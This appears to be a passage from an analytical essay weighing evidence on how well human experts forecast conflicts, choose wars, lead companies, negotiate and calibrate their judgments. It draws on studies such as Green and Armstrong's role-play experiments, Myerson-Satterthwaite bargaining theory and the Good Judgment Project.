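| Acting out the conflict | Students | 62% |

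The figures for imagined roles come from nine conflicts and the other figures from eight. When Green used the most common role-play result as the forecast for each conflict, it was right in seven of eight, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

Green and Armstrong think that judgment alone fails because the parties to a conflict act and react many times, and change as they do so. One person can't follow all of this in their head. A game theorist has to simplify the conflict before analysing it, which usually means leaving out emotion. Role-players don't have to analyse it. One makes an offer, another takes offence, a third suggests a compromise, and the group reaches a decision by a process something like the real one. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises only that the players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent.

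The results for imagined roles support this explanation. Participants who imagined the roles also considered each party's point of view, but they did so alone and scored about half as well as the groups who interacted. Extra effort or discussion probably doesn't explain the difference, because game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more on a conflict did slightly worse than those who spent less, and experts using analogies did no better when they collaborated.

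People may not believe a role-play even when it is right. Before a new electricity market opened in New Zealand, executives at Contact Energy played the managers of competing power generation companies. They behaved so differently in these roles from how they expected their competitors to behave that they ignored the exercise. One of Contact Energy's managers later told Green that the role-play had predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost".

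When students with no special knowledge role-played the situations, they produced the right outcome 62% of the time, compared with 32% for experts given the same kind of written description. Much of the experts' error was therefore avoidable. Their low accuracy is not evidence that the outcomes were close to random, and it doesn't establish a ceiling on how well a better method could forecast them.

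Experts' experience seems to have helped once they had a method for using it, which is a reason not to dismiss expertise. With structured analogies, experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

### How far can one trust these results?

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many people made forecasts about each. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 times if the methods were equally good. The other main finding, that experts barely beat guessing, is less secure. Green and Armstrong found no statistically significant difference between experts and guessing, but with so few conflicts they could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

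The conflicts may also have had unusually surprising outcomes. Students judging the dispute between Dutch artists and their government were right only 5% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. People score that far below chance when the sensible-looking answer is wrong. If Green and Armstrong tended to pick conflicts that made a good story, they made experts look worse than they would on ordinary disputes. Green found that role-play's advantage was about equally large for the conflicts that game theorists found easy and hard. This supports the comparison between methods but doesn't show how well experts would judge a typical conflict.

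Disguising the conflicts was necessary because participants might otherwise have remembered the outcomes, but it also kept experts from using much of what they would normally draw on. A specialist on Iraq and Syria who reads about two invented countries cannot use anything they know about the two governments. The Canadian intelligence analysts, who did well, knew which countries they were writing about and could ask colleagues. Green and Armstrong's study therefore mostly tests whether years of dealing with conflicts give someone a general ability to predict reactions from a description. The study offers little support for that idea, and this is relevant to Maloo's argument that experts learn from opponents to predict how people will react. It doesn't show how well a lawyer can predict a rival she has faced for ten years.

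The percentages also make the scoring look simpler than it was. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and in three conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched. He therefore had them rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The role-plays averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking stayed the same.

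Green and Armstrong are hardly neutral about role-play. Armstrong was recommending it before Green ran these studies, and Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. Their treatment of one case shows why this matters. In Green's first study, which covered six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, against 28% for unaided judgment. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design favoured game theory, and excluded a case about a company's drug policy because the description involved no interaction with another party. Without that case, the game theorists' average fell to 28%, against 27% for unaided judgment. The averages imply that the game theorists had predicted the excluded case correctly about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the role-players.

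Armstrong gave a reason for excluding the case, but only after seeing the results. Role-play still led by 64% to 37% with the case included, so its lead seems real. However, the claim that game theorists do no better than students partly depends on the exclusion.

Armstrong has been less careful when writing for a wider audience. In a column for Wharton Magazine, he reported that forecasts from structured analogies were right 60% of the time, but that was the figure for the best-qualified experts, and the overall figure was 46%. He also wrote that Tetlock's experts were no more accurate than novices, although the experts clearly beat the undergraduates. The role-play results should be replicated by people with no stake in them.

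### How often do states win the wars they start?

War provides a long but crude record of leaders choosing to fight, which is different from predicting a conflict from outside. Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* examined 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the states that started them won 55%. They won over 70% of the wars before 1900, but 43% of the 47 wars from 1900 on and a third of the 23 wars since 1945.

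Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars to win them, so they treat a failure to win as a sign of miscalculation. They conclude that miscalculation has become more common. They also find that relative power is often a poor guide to who will win, so outcomes depend more on factors like strategy and morale, which leaders find hard to measure in advance.

Their assumption doesn't always hold. Many people think Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 knowing Egypt could not win militarily, because he hoped a war would bring international pressure on Israel to return the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to win. No doubt he would have, but that doesn't mean he miscalculated. A leader may reasonably start a war he is unlikely to win if the likely result is still worth having.

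The decline over time is uncertain too. With four more victories, initiators would have won about half of the wars since 1945. Lindley and Schildkraut cite Page Fortna's research showing that more wars now end in ties, so initiators' defeats may not have risen as much as their wins have fallen. Great powers, at least, don't seem to have become much worse at choosing wars. In a study by Wang and Ray of great-power wars since 1495, which Lindley and Schildkraut also cite, initiators won 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% in successive centuries.

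A database of wars also leaves out the threats that worked. When one state is plainly stronger, the other often gives way without a war. Wars are more likely when the outcome is doubtful or somebody has made a mistake. This resembles Caplan's complaint that Tetlock left out the questions experts would nearly always have got right. A government could judge its opponents well in most disputes and still have a mediocre record in the few it fought.

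Some evidence suggests that leaders can be skilled at choosing wars. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states from 1816 to 1982 and found that democracies were significantly more likely to win the wars they started. This may be because leaders who fear losing office pick their wars more carefully. But democracies were also more likely to win when they were attacked, so they may simply fight better.

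Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004), which covers 104 wars, supports the prediction that initiators do worse the longer a war lasts. This pattern would appear if initiators who had judged their opponents correctly tended to win early, while those who had misjudged them fought on.

### Overconfidence on both sides

If each side in a war gives itself a 70% chance of winning, at least one is overconfident. Dominic Johnson, in a 2023 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that both attackers and defenders are prone to this. He quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found "at least some false optimism about relative power" before every major war since 1740. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also found that officials were overconfident, even when they had no war to justify.

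But Van Evera's finding covers only cases that ended in war. Leaders may have been just as optimistic in crises that ended peacefully, in which case optimism would not explain why some crises led to war and others didn't. Testing this requires comparing leaders' optimism in both kinds of crisis.

Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a statistical study that used secret alliances to measure mutual optimism. If two rivals each have an ally that the other doesn't know about, each has good reason to think it is stronger than the other believes. The study found that such mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%, a large relative increase, although conflict remained unlikely.

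The leaders in this example are wrong because their opponents have hidden something from them, so even leaders who reason well could make this mistake. They could partly protect themselves by becoming less confident when a seemingly weaker opponent refuses to back down, since that opponent may know something they don't.

### Do chief executives affect results beyond chance?

There are far more companies to study than wars. Management researchers estimate a "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company results that is associated with who was CEO, after accounting for the industry, the company and the year. In 2014 Markus Fitza argued in the Strategic Management Journal that much of this effect was indistinguishable from chance.

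Chance alone can make chief executives appear to affect profits. Suppose each company's yearly profit is pure luck and each executive stays for five years. Some executives will have more good years than others, so their five-year averages will differ. If a researcher groups the results by executive, the differences between these averages will account for about a fifth of the variation in profits. This false effect is larger when executives stay for less time. A researcher therefore has to show that the measured effect is larger than luck alone would produce.

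Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that CEOs' effect on company performance was significant and much larger than chance would produce. They used a multilevel model, a statistical method that allows for the unreliability of averages based on a few years. Fitza answered the same year that the effect was still mostly due to chance.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because luck can last for years. A long rise in the price of oil makes the head of an oil company look good, and a method that treats each year's luck as independent may credit the executive with the gains. Boards can add to the problem by dismissing executives after bad years. If results then return to normal, the successor appears to have caused the recovery.

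Even if researchers agreed on the size of the CEO effect, it would measure how much existing chief executives differ from each other, not how much strategy matters. The effect would be zero if all of them were equally skilled, whether they were brilliant or mediocre. A small CEO effect is therefore weak evidence that nobody could do much better.

Barak and Edelman also note that leaders who succeed in one setting often fail in another that looks similar, as Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple, did at NeXT. They add that a leader's success can be hard to judge even in hindsight, and give Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as an example.

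### What do the Swedish test scores show?

Barak and Edelman's figures on Swedish leaders come from research by Dal Bó and colleagues. The figures cover only men because they are based on the army's entrance tests. Barak and Edelman contrast jobs they think involve longer-range decisions, such as mayor or chief executive, with professions such as medicine and law.

| Occupation | Test score above average (standard deviations) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
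|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large companies scored lower than doctors on the army's test but earned three times as much. Doctors have to get through medical school, which selects for much the same abilities as the test, whereas mayors don't have to pass an exam. This difference in entry requirements could produce the gap in scores even if intelligence were just as useful to mayors as to doctors. The figures therefore need not mean that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range decisions.

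Selecting for several traits at once would also keep the leaders' average intelligence score down. Suppose that boards choose the most suitable person in every thousand, and that suitability depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, such as intelligence, energy, charm and willingness to move house. The people chosen would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability. On any single trait, they would average only a quarter of that (one divided by the square root of 16), or 0.84, which is almost exactly the score of the chief executives of large companies. Leaders could therefore have these scores even if intelligence were useful and its returns didn't diminish. The scores do suggest that intelligence is one qualification among many, or that boards treat it as one.

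Measuring the return to intelligence would require comparing how companies do under chief executives with higher and lower scores. The table's only hint of this return is that heads of larger companies scored higher. Intelligence may matter more in larger companies, but cleverer people may also make their companies grow, or larger companies may have more candidates to choose from.

Barak and Edelman's reply that companies would already have hired cleverer executives assumes that boards can tell who is good at the job. Even researchers with decades of data from many companies disagree about how much of the difference between executives is luck, and a board sees only a few people. Barak and Edelman themselves say that evaluations of human chief executives tend to be controversial. Boards could therefore undervalue intelligence for a long time without finding out.

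A reader who commented on the essay also questions the division between short-range and long-range jobs, pointing out that scientists pursue long plans too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it was not obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

### Why strategic skill is hard to measure

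Strategists' records usually contain too few cases to show how skilled they are. A general who wins 60% of battles against typical opponents in the long run still has a 37% chance of winning no more than five of any ten. An average general, who wins half, has a 38% chance of winning at least six. Ten battles are a lot for one career, but they hardly distinguish the two generals. Telling them apart reliably would take about two hundred battles, and by then the weapons and opponents would have changed.

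No one can see what a different choice would have led to, either. Syria released more water in 1975 and avoided a war. This may have been wise, or Iraq may have been bluffing, in which case Syria could have kept the water. Similarly, a government that deters an attack can't prove that one was coming.

The most misleading problem arises in zero-sum contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a player's record depends on the opponent's skill as well as their own. Two chess grandmasters may each score 50% against each other over many games, and so may two beginners, although either grandmaster would beat either beginner almost every time. Averaging over all players doesn't help, because every win is another player's loss, so the average is 50% however well everyone plays.

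The initiators' 55% success rate in war is therefore little evidence of how good generals and governments are at strategy. They may be poor at it, or both sides may be so skilled that their strengths cancel out. Such records don't support the reply from human failure, because experts with the same record might still beat an AI nearly every time. The records also don't show that humans are hard to beat. Testing that would require an outsider of known ability, or a different kind of player, to compete against the experts often enough for luck to even out. Games allow this, so researchers can measure an AI's skill at poker far more precisely than anyone can measure a general's skill at war.

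Green and Armstrong's tests avoid the zero-sum problem because they compare each forecast with what happened, so a student's better forecast doesn't make a game theorist's worse. But the parties to those old disputes couldn't adapt to the forecasters the way a live opponent would.

Real conflicts are also seldom entirely zero-sum. Both sides in a war lose lives and money that a settlement would have saved, which, as Johnson notes, is why political scientists find war puzzling. When two sides can gain or lose together, an observer who knows what each wants can compare the result with the best deal available to both. Two equally matched negotiators who fail to reach that deal have done badly, even if neither has beaten the other.

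## How well do experienced negotiators bargain?

Negotiating involves both maximizing a deal's total value to the two sides and dividing that value between them. In experiments where researchers set the payoffs, people often accept one deal when another would have been better for both sides. Some deals also fail without anyone making a mistake, because each side has good reason to hide what it would accept.

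### Enlarging the gain and dividing it

Suppose a factory is buying a machine and still has to agree with the seller on the delivery and payment dates. The table shows what each issue is worth to a side that gets its way completely. Meeting halfway is worth half as much to each side.

| Issue | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery (the buyer wants it soon, the seller later) | £8,000 | £2,000 |
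| Payment (the buyer wants it late, the seller now) | £2,000 | £8,000 |

If the buyer and seller meet halfway on both issues, each side gains £5,000. If the seller delivers soon and the buyer pays now, each gains £8,000. Researchers call this kind of trade logrolling. Both sides may be pleased with the halfway deal, but together they gain £6,000 less than they would from the trade.

The price of the machine only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain. If the buyer then wins a discount of £3,000, it gains £11,000 and the seller gains £5,000, but the total is still £16,000. Toughness may help a buyer win the discount, but it doesn't help the two sides discover the trade, because each has to learn what the other cares about.

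### Assuming that the other side wants the opposite

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) tested whether people miss such trades because they misjudge the other side's interests. According to *To Err Is Human* (Drake, 1995), 180 people bargained over financing, tax, delivery date and colour in a simulated car sale. Two issues mattered more to one side and two to the other. At the start, after five minutes and at the end, the negotiators guessed how much the other side would earn from each possible settlement.

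Nearly all of them made what Thompson and Hastie call the fixed-sum error. They assumed the other side cared as much about each issue as they did and wanted the opposite. For example, a seller who could earn between nothing and $4,000 on financing would guess that the buyer's earnings fell from $4,000 to nothing in the same steps. The negotiators therefore fought over every issue instead of trading concessions.

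People did most of their learning about the other side's interests in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) conclude that what matters is how soon negotiators correct the false belief. The difference in earnings doesn't prove this, because able negotiators might both learn faster and bargain better for other reasons.

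People can also miss an interest they share. In another of Thompson's simulations, the two sides wanted the same outcome on two of eight issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two (Bazerman, 2003, *The Mythical Fixed Pie*). For example, an employee who wants more training might assume that management probably won't want to give it, and so ask for less than both would like.

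Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements, in which both sides would have preferred another readily available agreement, are pervasive. Usually neither side notices the shared interest, but people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they do.

A related habit is to think less of an offer because the other side made it. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, while 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union when it was attributed to Ronald Reagan. Some suspicion is reasonable, since Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something bad for his own country, but it is a mistake to infer that a proposal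 good for one side must be bad for the other.

These experiments probably exaggerate some failures and miss others. The negotiators had a short time with a stranger, and the researchers decided what each outcome was worth. Outside the laboratory, a deal that looks poor may suit someone who wants to finish quickly, and Drake notes that divorcing couples often use mediation to hurt each other. On the other hand, real negotiators must work out what they want without a payoff sheet. They may also face several parties at once, which could make bargaining harder, although Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found that people expect less conflict of interest in such talks than with a single opponent.

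### Do experience and training help?

Professionals make the same mistakes. Bazerman, who taught negotiation at Harvard Business School, asked executives why they had missed beneficial trades in a simulation, and they said they hadn't known such trades were possible. This is a teacher's report rather than a controlled comparison with novices, but it suggests a career in business doesn't reliably teach people to look for trades.

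Practice improves some negotiating skills much more than others. In *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, Thompson found that people who had practised logrolling could later use it in different negotiations, but their ability to recognise shared interests hardly improved.

Poor feedback may explain the difference. Negotiators who concede an issue that matters less to them for one that matters more can see that they gained from the exchange. But those who meet the other side halfway on a shared interest never find out that the other side would gladly have gone further. Even negotiators who agree on what both sides want can learn the wrong lesson. In Thompson's eight-issue simulation, they often believed they had beaten the other side on the shared issue, which would make them more confident in their persuasiveness but no better at finding shared interests.

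Movius (2008) notes in *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training* that experiments of this kind have generally supported the argument that people who negotiate by intuition get worse deals. That is a reason to offer training, but it doesn't show that training removes the errors. Thompson's results suggest that a course should spend more time on shared interests than on trades, since people learn to make trades through practice.

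The best evidence on how professionals bargain for real money comes from the wholesale trade in used cars. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen analysed about 265,000 cases in which a buyer and a seller exchanged offers after an auction. He estimates that 17% to 24% of pairs failed to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and that these failures lost 12% to 23% of the possible gains. The two sides bargained only over price, so they could not have missed trades between issues. They failed partly because neither knew what the other would accept.

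### Why some good deals fail without a mistake

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can prevent good deals however well people bargain. They consider a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only knows a range for what it is worth to the other. The ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that there is a deal worth making. The theorem is that no method of bargaining can bring about every deal that would benefit both, as long as three conditions hold:

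- Each side does what is best for itself, given how the other behaves.
- Neither side has to take part if it expects to lose by doing so.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

To prove that no method of bargaining, including weeks of haggling, can achieve every good deal, Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine a mediator. Each side privately tells the mediator what the object is worth to them, and the mediator works out what they would have done in the haggling and imposes the same result. Neither side has a reason to lie, because the mediator already uses their best strategy for them. Any result of self-interested haggling is therefore also the result of some scheme in which neither side gains by lying, so it is enough to show that no such scheme can achieve every good deal.

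The mediator has to pay to keep both sides honest. Suppose it wants a sale whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. To stop the buyer from understating its value, the mediator can charge a price equal to the seller's value, which the buyer can't influence. To stop the seller from overstating, it can pay the seller the buyer's full value. But then the mediator pays out more than it collects in every deal, and the shortfall equals the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other scheme avoids the need for a subsidy.

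The theorem has exceptions. Suppose the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. The only good deal is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves it. The theorem also assumes that people don't mind risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible if people dislike risk enough, since someone who fears losing the deal has less reason to bluff.

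### A worked example

Suppose the object's value to the seller and its value to the buyer are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a procedure for this case in which both sides write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no deal.

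A buyer who bids the full value *v* makes the most deals but pays too much for them. The best bid *b* depends on what the seller does, so suppose that the seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer bids slightly more, it gains some extra deals, each worth *v* − *b*. But it also pays half of the increase in every deal it would have made anyway, and the chance of those is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The best bid balances the two effects:

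*v* − *b* = ½ (*b* − ¼), which gives *b* = ⅔*v* + 1/12

By the same reasoning, a seller who values the object at *c* should ask for ⅔*c* + ¼, which produces the range of prices we assumed. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to the other. Economists call such a pair an equilibrium, and this one is the linear equilibrium because both formulas are straight lines.

Now suppose the object is worth 0.60 to the buyer and 0.40 to the seller. The buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, although a price of 0.50 would have left both better off. In general, they trade only if the object is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller.

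This happens 9/32 of the time, or about 28%, but a good deal exists half the time. Perfect strategists therefore miss 44% of the good deals. The deals they miss are the least valuable, so they lose a smaller share of the possible gains. Their expected gains are 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 they would get if every good deal went through. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this example no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure does better.

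Less sophisticated people might do better or worse than this. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) calculates when they would trade if each reasoned only one or two steps ahead. The shares of possible gains in the table follow from those results.

| What each side assumes about the other | Smallest difference in value at which they trade | Share of possible gains |
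|---|---|---|
| It names a price at random | 1/2 | 50% |
| It assumes that we name a price at random | 1/6 | Over 90% |
| It gives the best reply to our strategy (linear equilibrium) | 1/4 | 84% |

People who think two steps ahead expect the other side to be greedier than it is, so they make generous offers and lose few deals. A more strategic buyer could earn more from such a seller by bidding lower, but the pair would then miss more good deals. Greater strategic skill can therefore increase a negotiator's own earnings while reducing the two sides' combined gain.

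### Do people do better when they can talk?

When people can't talk to each other, they behave roughly as the theory predicts. In eight experiments with this procedure, Radner and Schotter (*The Sealed Bid Mechanism*) found that people captured a large part of the possible gains and that their bids resembled the linear equilibrium. Sopher and Sopher (2012, *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*) found that silent traders captured 73% of the possible gains when values ran from 0 to 100.

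Talking first shouldn't help self-interested strategists get past 84%, because the theorem also covers bargaining with conversation. A buyer would lie about what the object is worth. But *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that people who talked before bidding did better than the best equilibrium, especially if they talked face to face. They did this by agreeing on a price that reflected what the object was worth to each of them, and then both bidding it. In similar experiments, some pairs told each other their true values.

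These people were more honest than the theory assumes, or at least honest often enough for a partner to believe them, but they weren't better strategists. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) cites earlier research suggesting that many people dislike lying even when it would benefit them.

Their own experiment shows the limits of this honesty. The object was worth 10 or 70 to the seller and 30 or 90 to the buyer. As in the exception with a fixed price, the theorem doesn't rule out full efficiency here. Perfect strategists could make every good deal if the seller asked for 30 when the object was worth 10 to them and 70 otherwise, and the buyer bid 30 when it was worth 30 to them and 70 otherwise. People didn't find this solution. Talking face to face helped, but some still misstated their values, and some of those pairs missed deals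 they could have made.

How people communicate also seems to matter. In Sopher and Sopher's experiment, traders who used typed chat before learning their own values captured 81% of the gains. Those who chatted afterwards, when they could lie about their values, captured 70%, slightly less than the traders who didn't chat. Each figure comes from a single session with about 20 people, so the small differences may be due to chance. In an experiment on a different kind of bargaining, Backstrom, Eckel and Rholes found that people who communicated digitally made efficient decisions 22.5 percentage points less often than people who met in person, and the gap persisted as they gained experience.

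Humans can therefore exceed a limit that applies to perfectly selfish strategists, but only when both sides are willing to be honest. This willingness helps in talks between people who trust each other, but someone who has learned to sound trustworthy can exploit it by lying about what they would accept.

### Which failures could a more able bargainer avoid?

Missing possible trades and shared interests is the most avoidable failure, and the remedies take more patience than brilliance. Bazerman advises negotiators to ask more questions and to make several offers at once. If a seller offers three packages that are equally profitable to it, it can learn from the buyer's reactions which issues the buyer cares about, even if the buyer rejects all three. Bazerman also recommends Howard Raiffa's "post-settlement settlement", in which the two sides sign a deal and then ask a third party to look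 for one that both prefer. Either side can veto the new deal and keep the old one.

This advice is mostly compatible with Maloo's argument that opponents punish negotiators for revealing too much, because negotiators can reveal what they care about without revealing the worst deal they would accept. Telling a supplier that fast delivery matters more than late payment helps both sides find a trade, while revealing the highest price one would pay mainly helps the supplier. Sharing priorities still carries some risk, since a supplier who learns that delivery is vital may charge more for it.

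Skill can recover only part of the losses from private information. Sopher and Sopher's silent traders lost 27% of the possible gains. Perfect strategists would still have lost about 16%, so better bidding could have saved about 11 percentage points. Larsen also finds that private information isn't the only reason used-car deals fail, so dealers have some room to improve.

A more capable bargainer could also find out more about the other side before making an offer. If a buyer could work out exactly what a car was worth to the dealer, it could offer slightly more than that and refuse to go higher. Every deal that could benefit both sides would go through, but the buyer would take nearly all of the gain. The dealer would therefore have a reason to hide the information, and the buyer's advantage would last only as long as it could detect the dealer's attempts to mislead it.

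The two sides can overcome the problem together if they can check each other's claims. Sopher and Sopher let some traders agree, before they knew their own values, to have both values revealed after the trade and to split the gain equally. When they had this option, traders captured 87% of the possible gains without talking, although only 61% of pairs used it.

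## Do experts fail for lack of feedback, from faulty judgment, or because the world is unpredictable?

Experts in politics and strategy could fail for several reasons, each with a different implication for AI. If they fail because they never learn how good their decisions were, an AI that learns from results will lack the same feedback. If they reason badly, an AI could do better with the same information. If events depend on things nobody can know in time, that limits both human and AI forecasters. These causes can combine. For example, people may stay overconfident, which is a fault of judgment, because nobody scores their forecasts.

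### When does experience produce good intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the two spent several years looking for disagreements and found few.

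They agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and people must have a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns work under both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature.

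People can't tell by introspection whether their intuition meets these conditions, because a baseless hunch can feel as convincing as a skilled one. This is especially hard when only some of a job's tasks meet them. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments about a country, but feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman thinks analysts' success at short-term judgments makes them overconfident in their long-term ones.

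### Kind and wicked learning environments

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he diagnosed, and their illness seemed to confirm his skill.

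*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more precise by comparing the situation in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. For example, a manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test never sees how the others would have done. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is.

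Randomness alone doesn't make a learning environment wicked. If a test's errors are random rather than systematic, a manager can learn how well it predicts performance by watching enough employees. But more experience may not help when the situations people learn from differ systematically from those where they apply what they learned.

Political decision-makers often face the same problem as the manager, since a government that rejects a treaty never sees what the treaty would have done. Opponents who adapt create another mismatch, because they may no longer behave as they did when the expert was learning about them. Hogarth and colleagues consider changing environments wicked unless people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

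Mistakes in a kind environment, where feedback is good, are probably due to faulty judgment, but mistakes in a wicked one may be due to what people had the chance to learn. Hogarth and Soyer tested this by giving people probability problems that most get wrong and letting them watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants then answered quite accurately. Many errors that look like faulty reasoning may therefore come from a lack of experience.

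### Splitting the Brier score

A forecaster's record can show how much of the error is due to poor calibration. Suppose someone gives many statements the same probability *p*, and a share *f* of them turn out to be true. Their average Brier score is:

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The term (*p* − *f*)² measures miscalibration. It would be zero if the person said *f* instead of *p*, but the term *f*(1 − *f*) would remain. To score a whole set of forecasts, one calculates both terms for each stated probability and averages them, weighting each probability by how often the person used it.

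Friedman's security officials gave some statements a 90% chance of being true, and 57% of them were. These statements scored 0.354 on average. Miscalibration accounts for (0.90 − 0.57)², or 0.109, of that score, and the remaining 0.245 is 0.57 × 0.43.

Friedman also reports what happened when officials and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers said 95%:

| Who said 95% | How often they were right | Miscalibration | Remainder | Total |
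|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 62% | 0.109 | 0.236 | 0.345 |
| Good Judgment volunteers | 85% | 0.010 | 0.128 | 0.138 |

The volunteers were better on both measures, but they answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much more they knew.

The remainder includes both irreducible error and error the forecaster could have avoided by using more of the available information. Anna, who gave every incumbent a 50% chance in the earlier example, was perfectly calibrated and scored 0.25. Nobody could tell from her record alone that a better score was possible, but Ben scored 0.16 on the same elections, so at least 0.09 of her remainder was avoidable. A better forecaster can therefore show that some of the remainder is avoidable, but even when nobody has done better, some of the error may still be avoidable.

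Most of the officials' answers concerned present facts that anyone could have looked up, so the irreducible error on those questions was zero. The officials' errors there came from what they didn't know rather than from unpredictability in the world.

### How much can training correct?

Friedman's two-minute text on overconfidence improved officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), mainly by making them more cautious. The 689 officials who read it gave answers that were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the 643 who didn't, and this extra caution accounts for 91% of the improvement. The text gave them no information about NATO or oil exports, so they did better with the same knowledge.

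Much of the miscalibration remained among officials who read the text. A perfectly calibrated person can't expect to score worse than 0.250, because *f*(1 − *f*) is never larger than that. Miscalibration therefore added at least 0.041 to the scores of officials who didn't read the text. Reading it removed 0.017, at most about two fifths of what miscalibration had added. Friedman could survey each official only once, so he doesn't know whether the improvement lasted.

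The officials probably had little chance to correct themselves earlier. Every group told Friedman that it had never received this kind of feedback or known that anyone could collect it. The reading was also a form of feedback, although it described other people's mistakes.

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence of lasting improvement. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and by 1% if they had training and worked in teams. About an hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year.

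Moore and colleagues contrast these forecasters with Tetlock's earlier experts, who had no training, practice or reward for accuracy, and no timely, unambiguous feedback. The tournament provided all of these at once, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of feedback. It does show that people can forecast world politics without being severely overconfident.

### Bias, information and noise

Calibration isn't the only thing that can go wrong with judgment. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain forecasting errors using two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters have to say how likely it is that both will be heads:

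- **Information:** Someone who knows nothing should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss can say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.
- **Bias:** Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will give forecasts that are too high on average.
- **Noise:** Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also switch between 50% and 0%, but the changes will have nothing to do with the result.

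They applied this model to forecasts that people in the Good Judgment Project made 30 days before a question closed. Eliminating noise would reduce the typical group's error by about 50%, eliminating bias would reduce it by about 25%, and perfect information would remove the remaining 25%. Perfect information here means knowing everything, including what hasn't happened yet, so the last 25% includes all the irreducible error.

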